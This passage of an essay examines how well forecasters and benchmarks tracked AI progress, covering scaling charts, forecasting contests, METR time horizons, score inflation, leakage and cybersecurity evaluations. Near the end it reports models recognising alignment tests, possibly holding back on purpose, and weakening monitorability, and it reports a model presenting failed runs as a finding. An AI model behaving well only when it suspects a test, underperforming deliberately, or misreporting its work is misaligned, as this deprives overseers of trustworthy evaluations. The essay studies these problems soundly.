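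Finnveden had drawn the original chart more than a year earlier. Each dot shows one model's result on one benchmark, or standard test. The dot's height is the model's score, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is Finnveden's guess at the best possible score. For example, on a four-choice test with an estimated maximum of 95%, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly would be at (60 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.5. The dot's horizontal position is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of an unfamiliar text. For each benchmark, Finnveden fitted the dots with an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly at first, steeply in the middle, and slowly again near the maximum.

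Google hadn't published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden estimated it using OpenAI's scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size (540 billion parameters for PaLM) and the amount of training data (780 billion tokens). Finnveden fitted the curves to the GPT-3 results alone, so PaLM's scores could be used to test them.

PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. It was on the curve for common-sense reasoning and reading, and below it for question answering, passage completion, and Winograd schemas. Its average was almost exactly on the curve. Finnveden put little weight on the average because it counted every benchmark equally, even though some are much less robust than SuperGLUE.

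GPT-3 was two years old by then. Researchers usually find ways to get better results from the same size and data, and PaLM's developers said they had made some improvements. Finnveden therefore saw an on-trend score after two years as more like a below-trend one. But PaLM's scores may have been better for its true loss than they appeared. GPT-3's loss was slightly worse than the scaling laws predicted, and if PaLM's was too, Finnveden placed PaLM too far along the chart.

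### Why the same result should move some people and not others

A result that matches a trend can still give new information to someone who doubted the trend would continue. Suppose two forecasters agree that advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2035 if the trend continues and a 10% chance if it stalls. They also agree that PaLM had a 100% chance of scoring on trend if the trend was continuing and a 20% chance if it was stalling. They disagree only about how likely the trend was to continue.

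| Chance that the trend continues, before PaLM | Chance of AI before 2035, before PaLM | After an on-trend result | After a result well below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 43% | 10% |
| 95% | 48% | 50% | 10% |

The doubter should shift by 13 percentage points and the believer by only two. The believer already expected a result like PaLM's and would have had to shift a lot only if it hadn't appeared. One of Finnveden's readers took the believer's view and wrote that neither PaLM's cost nor its sudden gains on some tasks surprised anyone who had been paying attention. If many Metaculus forecasters were doubters in March 2022, part of their six-year shift was reasonable even though PaLM was only on trend.

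Chinchilla, the DeepMind result that had pushed Cotra's estimate later, changed the scaling laws. Under the older laws, the best amount of training data grew as the model's size to the power of 0.7, so a model 1,000 times larger needed about 126 times as much data, compared with 1,000 times as much under Chinchilla's. According to a calculation in the comments on Finnveden's post, this change raised the computing power needed to train a model of roughly the brain's size by a factor of about 300.

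Chinchilla had the opposite implication for forecasts that extrapolated test scores. One reader overlaid the published graphs and estimated that, at very large scales, its training recipe would reach the same performance with a hundredth of the computing power. Finnveden replied that this estimate was too crude. The older scaling laws already called for more data at such scales, so the true saving was probably smaller. If the reader's estimate and the figure for the other forecasting method had both been right, Chinchilla would have widened the gap between the two methods' estimates by a factor of about 30,000.

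### Steinhardt's contest

Finnveden expected harder tests to be more informative than the ones on the chart, since models had almost solved some of those. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had already commissioned forecasts on such tests. In August 2021, his group asked paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first set of predictions with the results.

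| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, with pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and the results for MATH and MMLU fell far out in the tails. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tested robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when someone tries to make it fail.

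The MATH result depended on a coincidence, because Google published it on 30 June, the day the question closed. The model was Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too high. But a later release would only have postponed the forecasters' error, because they had expected a score of just over 50% in 2025.

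Poor forecasters or a poor website also can't explain the miss. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought that even without the limit, 50.3% would very probably have been above their 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected group, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit, and the June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt had thought even Hypermind's predictions for MATH were aggressive, and somebody had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

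Forecasters then improved. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the scores for June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of that prediction, a slight overestimate of progress, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus community did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters predicted MATH well but missed MMLU badly for a second time. Forecasters had corrected much of their error on MATH after a single published score, Minerva's.

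### Forecasts made after the launches

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the superforecasters' median date of 2060 for advanced AI, is a harder test of what people had learned from the launches. Its 169 participants could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which gave them more than five months to consider PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

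| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress. The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. They would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but by at most about 4 to 1 if they amounted to a single event. Only between five and nine AI experts answered the tournament's questions about timelines.

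The forecasters were cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither individuals nor the combined forecasts beat a formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so it doesn't show whose timelines to trust.

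AI researchers did no better in a survey that closed about three months before ChatGPT appeared. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that 740 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. By the time Alexander wrote in 2023, nine had happened, all earlier than the researchers' median dates. Any milestone reached by then had to be early, because every median date was 2024 or later. The stronger evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Some of the milestones had happened before the survey. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers put that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

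### The record from 2025 to late 2026

Most forecasters continued to underestimate progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The table gives several comparisons from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
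| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

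Todd had been more optimistic than most people about both test scores. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Events that the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd admits to misreading the S-shaped curve, among other mistakes. Near the bottom of the curve, scores grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. After a rise from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who thinks in percentage points will expect the next step to add two more points, when it is more likely to add several. Todd was also unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends.

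Some forecasts were good, and a few were too aggressive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in a survey about the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on a test of machine learning research, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for a year later was an avoidable miss, because other people had read the trend correctly.

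*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described superintelligence arriving within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the pace it described. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that estimate to about 75%. However, the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most forecasters had expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

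### Time horizons

Test scores are hard to compare over many years, because models eventually get nearly everything right and researchers move on to a new test. METR, the organisation that studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic, uses a scale without a maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating each task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

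METR runs each model six times on every task, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, and the model's horizon is h, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a horizon of two hours, a model would succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. It isn't the time the model spends working, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

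Unlike a gallery of chosen demonstrations, the time-horizon measure counts failures, but it averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

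METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a little more than tripling each year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added tasks far longer than those in the original set and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

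The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A plausible systematic error, however, could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal increases in the horizon can also differ in difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

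Cotra's January 2026 forecast started from the seven-month trend. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was very noisy because METR had few tasks of that length and models had nearly solved the whole set, but even the bottom of the range roughly matched the previous record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. Todd found that forecasters had also underestimated progress on the stricter 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times in five. Most expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

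A computer can check the answers to all these tasks. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Right direction, weaker grounds

Progress since 2022 has exceeded most forecasts, including many by people who had seen all three launches. Forecasters who moved to earlier dates in spring 2022 therefore moved in the right direction, but that doesn't mean the jokes and pictures were good reasons to move.

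Later progress can't show whether the whale joke was good evidence in April 2022, because a forecaster who had shortened their timelines for a reason unrelated to AI would now have the same record. The progress of the next four years was about as probable if the joke was a lucky pick as if it was typical of PaLM, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Most of that progress came from larger training runs and from methods that developers had yet to invent.

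It would be stronger evidence if people who relied on demonstrations had forecast better than people who relied on measurements, but nobody seems to have scored forecasters that way. The tournament comes closest, and its participants couldn't beat a formula that doesn't use demonstrations. The horizon in METR's data also grew smoothly from 2019 to 2025, with no sign of a turning point in spring 2022, although METR measured too few models from around then to reveal a brief jump.

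Minerva provides the strongest support for treating the demonstrations as evidence. PaLM's average on Finnveden's chart was unremarkable, and its score on grade-school mathematics was only three percentage points above the previous record. But Google's chosen examples included five multi-step puzzles that PaLM solved and GPT-3 did not, and a viewer might have concluded that PaLM could reason better than its average scores suggested. Within three months, Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training, supported that conclusion by raising the MATH record from 7% to 50%. However, the viewer could not have known how many puzzles PaLM had failed, and could not have inferred from Gato's stacked blocks or DALL-E 2's teddy bears that mathematics was about to improve so quickly.

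## Can systematic evaluations mislead forecasters too?

Much of the case that forecasters underestimated AI rests on test scores, such as Minerva's 50% on MATH. But a score's value as evidence depends on how much computation the developer allowed, whether the model had already seen the questions, how much room the test left for improvement, and how closely the questions resemble the work a forecaster cares about.

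### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and said it had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by the research group Epoch AI. No earlier model had scored above 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it scored about 10%.

The 15-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290, so the standard errors were roughly 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, and the gap is about four times its standard error.

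Computing power is probably part of the explanation. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, had said at the announcement that the 25% came from aggressive settings for the computing power used while answering. With more computing power, a model can reason for longer, or write many solutions and return the most common answer. Epoch AI said OpenAI might also have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and check its work.

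The released o3 was also a different model from the December version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier one on its own benchmark. The foundation said the released model was tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less compute than the one it had tested.

The question sets also differed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The December version scored 25%, solving about 45 of the 180 older problems. If the later set of 290 included all 180, solving only the same 45 would have given a score of about 16%. The released model solved only about 29, or 10%.

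OpenAI did not make up the 25% score, and its launch results included a lower bound close to Epoch AI's 10%. But a forecaster who took 25% as the score of a model that people could soon use would have overestimated the improvement. The odds, which are a suitable measure on the lower part of an S-shaped curve, rise by a factor of 16 from 2% to 25%, but by a factor of only about 5 from 2% to 10%.

The mistake would not have mattered for long, since the best score on FrontierMath had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. A result that takes a very large amount of compute still shows what is possible, and it may show what cheaper models will do a year later. It mainly misleads people who want to know what a model can do now at an ordinary price.

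Developers' own scores are not always inflated. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own runs. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%. Mistral reported 48.6% for one of its models, lower than Epoch AI's 51.3%. The standard errors were about 2.6 and 2.7 points, so both differences could be due to chance.

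Settings can also distort a comparison between models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. According to the software vendor MindStudio, Astra got this score with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. MindStudio considers that reasonable, because a shipped product may do the same, but objects that OpenAI's chart compared Astra with older models tested under less favourable conditions. If so, some of the apparent progress came from the adapter.

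### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train models on much of the internet, and the training data may include test questions with their answers. If a model can solve 40% of unfamiliar questions and has memorised the answers to 20% of a test, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%. A forecaster who compares this with the 40% scored by an earlier model that had memorised none of the answers will see 12 points of progress where there was none. Old questions also tend to spread as people discuss them, so leakage can grow over time and look like a steady upward trend.

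Epoch AI warns that models' training data may have included similar or even identical questions. It publishes logs of models' answers, but makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA so that bots can't collect the questions. For FrontierMath, it shows logs for only ten public questions. The o3 result raised a related worry, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders couldn't check whether it kept that agreement.

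One way to look for leakage is to test the same skill on newer material. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a test with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which players build a deck of cards. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. But the game is nearly a decade old and models have a lot of information about it, so the researchers also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026.

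| Runs won at the hardest difficulty | Slay the Spire | Slay the Spire 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | About 95% |

Astra did better on the sequel, but that doesn't rule out leakage, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. As a rough measure of how much easier, the human win rate rose from 85% to 95%, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 3.4. If Astra's odds had risen by the same factor, it would have won about 41% of its runs on the sequel.

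Astra's actual score of 35% is a little lower than predicted, which might mean that familiarity had helped it on the original. The evidence for this is thin, because the prediction would be 36% if the top players' rate on the sequel were 94% instead of 95%. People also had far longer to practise the original. Prior knowledge may have raised Astra's score on the original, but most of its skill carried over to the sequel, which it knew much less about.

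### Scores near the maximum

OpenAI's launch page also says Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that these scores are at the limit of what the tests can measure.

Near a test's maximum score, a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score. Suppose one model fails 2% of the time and another fails 0.2% of the time. On a test of 50 questions, the weaker model gets everything right 36% of the time, so it will often tie with the stronger one. A forecaster who watches only this test may conclude that progress has stopped.

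Something similar happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes the apparent tie partly to tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap between them.

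People also confused two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that really was close to GPT-5.5, but the organisations in Anthropic's programme received a much stronger one. The early test results therefore understated the capability of the model those organisations had, whereas the announced version of o3 had been better than the one people could use.

The true maximum of a test can be well below 100%. ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, contains 898 real flaws, and a model succeeds if it uses a flaw to run code of its own choosing. The test's makers estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score. A model that succeeded on 60% of the flaws would be close to the top, but a forecaster who saw only the raw score would think it had much more room to improve.

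New tests don't stay informative for long either. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the tests that could still distinguish between the best models. By October, Astra had scored 100% on it.

### What the Mythos launch established

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. An attacker needs both skills, but a model might notice that a piece of code mishandles memory without being able to use the mistake to break in. Epoch AI assessed the two claims separately and reached different conclusions about them.

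The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one scale and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months, so the size of its lead is less certain than the fact that it was ahead. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from one to five.

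The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran its own tests of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If Mythos Preview and one rival were equally good and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. This result alone would be weak evidence, but the other tests agree with it.

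Epoch AI had no suitable test of finding flaws on which models could still score much higher, so it counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These figures don't account for the amount of searching. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a company that searches much harder will find more flaws even with an old model.

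Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a startup, said that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding one unprompted in a large program. Mythos Preview also examined curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. But other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

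Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A direct test would give the old and new models the same code and budget. Until someone runs that test, a forecaster can count the launch as evidence of faster progress in exploiting flaws, but should give much less weight to the large number of newly found flaws.

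### Real work at Epoch AI

A test can leave out what makes a job hard even if its questions are new and models score well below the maximum. In October 2026, Epoch AI examined how much this matters by having six models attempt 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

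In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models on each task by the share of requirements they met, using the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again covered six models. Staff graded the work by hand, and no model met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but on the real work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

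A forecaster who had relied on the index would have expected similar results. The results may have differed partly because an index can give the same total to models with different strengths. A lead in mathematics, for example, helps little in designing a chart. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, among the previous versions, Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and had the record score in mathematics, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

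The models also made mistakes in areas that benchmarks seldom measure. In November, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. In October, GPT-6 Astra made an error that anyone who tests AI would recognize. While running a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

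A score of 65% doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job, just as Gato's 50% threshold didn't mean half of a human expert's skill. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of the October tasks.

The statement that no model passed any task should also be read with care. Before the October results, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If testers drop every task that models master, models will always fail the remaining ones, no matter how much of the job they have taken over. In the November study, two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

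There were also few tasks. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 11 tasks, the average gap has a standard error of 20/√11, or about 6 points, so a 17-point difference is probably real, but a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

Tests of real work can show fast progress too. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though with better software around the model. By November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. A forecaster who had dismissed rising benchmark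 scores because agents failed nearly all the freelance work would have been wrong within about a year.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

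A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and may act as usual even if it does believe it. But the figure limits what good behaviour in the test can prove. Suppose, as a bad case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it has thought of being tested and misbehaves in 5% of other cases. In 1,000 trials, only about 40 would involve no thought of a test, so the tester would see about two failures. The measured failure rate would be 0.2%, which is 25 times lower than the rate when the model hasn't thought of being tested. Those 40 trials would not be a random sample either, since they would probably be the ones that looked least like tests.

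Testers can sometimes detect the problem by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the research behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents in ways like this are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The effect on timelines depends on what is being forecast. A model can hardly fake a correct proof, so suspecting that it is being tested can't raise its mathematics score much, though it could lower the score if the model deliberately held back. Forecasts of when companies will trust AI to work unsupervised depend more on behaviour, and a good result on a behavioural test is weaker evidence than it looks if the model suspected it was being tested.

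### What testers could report

Several groups are trying to make scores easier to interpret by standardising what testers publish. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had judged one existing benchmark sound and three flawed, and could not judge four others because it lacked information.

Error bars help readers avoid mistaking luck for progress. Some benchmark makers now run each prompt eight times and publish a 95% confidence interval with the average. With error bars shown, readers would give little weight to the small differences on GPQA Diamond. However, error bars don't correct for favourable settings. Those on the two o3 scores would have been fairly narrow and would not have overlapped.

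Reporting the number of attempts exposes best-of-N selection inside a score. Most of the cybersecurity tests that Epoch AI combined for its Mythos review counted a single attempt. But one of Anthropic's tests counted a success if any of eight attempts worked, and two of OpenAI's allowed 12 and 16. Suppose a model succeeds on every task with a probability of 20% per attempt:

| Attempts allowed | Score |
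|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 12 | 93% |
| 16 | 97% |

A reader who compared these scores without knowing the number of attempts could take one model for four very different ones.

Elicitation effort means how hard the tester worked to get the best out of a model, including the prompts, tools, computing power and time used. Stating it addresses the fault in the o3 comparison. If OpenAI had published a curve of o3's score against the compute used on each question, readers could have seen what to expect at an ordinary price as well as at the highest setting. OpenAI did something similar for computer use in 2026, when it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for an earlier model, so the improvement didn't come from letting Astra work for longer.

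Outsiders can use item-level outputs, meaning the model's answer to each question and the mark it received, to look for leakage and ceilings. To look for leakage, they can check whether the model does suspiciously well on older or public questions. To look for a ceiling, they can check whether its last few failures come from faulty questions. Item-level outputs would also have revealed the blank answers in Astra's botched experiment. A project called Every Eval Ever makes such checks easier by defining a common format for data from test runs and collecting results in that format.

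The drawback of publishing the answers is that they can give away the questions. A tester could instead release each question's mark and date but keep the wording private. Readers could then compare results on old and new questions, though they would have to take the tester's word that the questions were sound.

Better reporting can't fix a test that leaves out the hard parts of a job. The test needs different tasks and usually people to judge the results, as in Hong's study, so it is slower and more expensive to run than most benchmarks.
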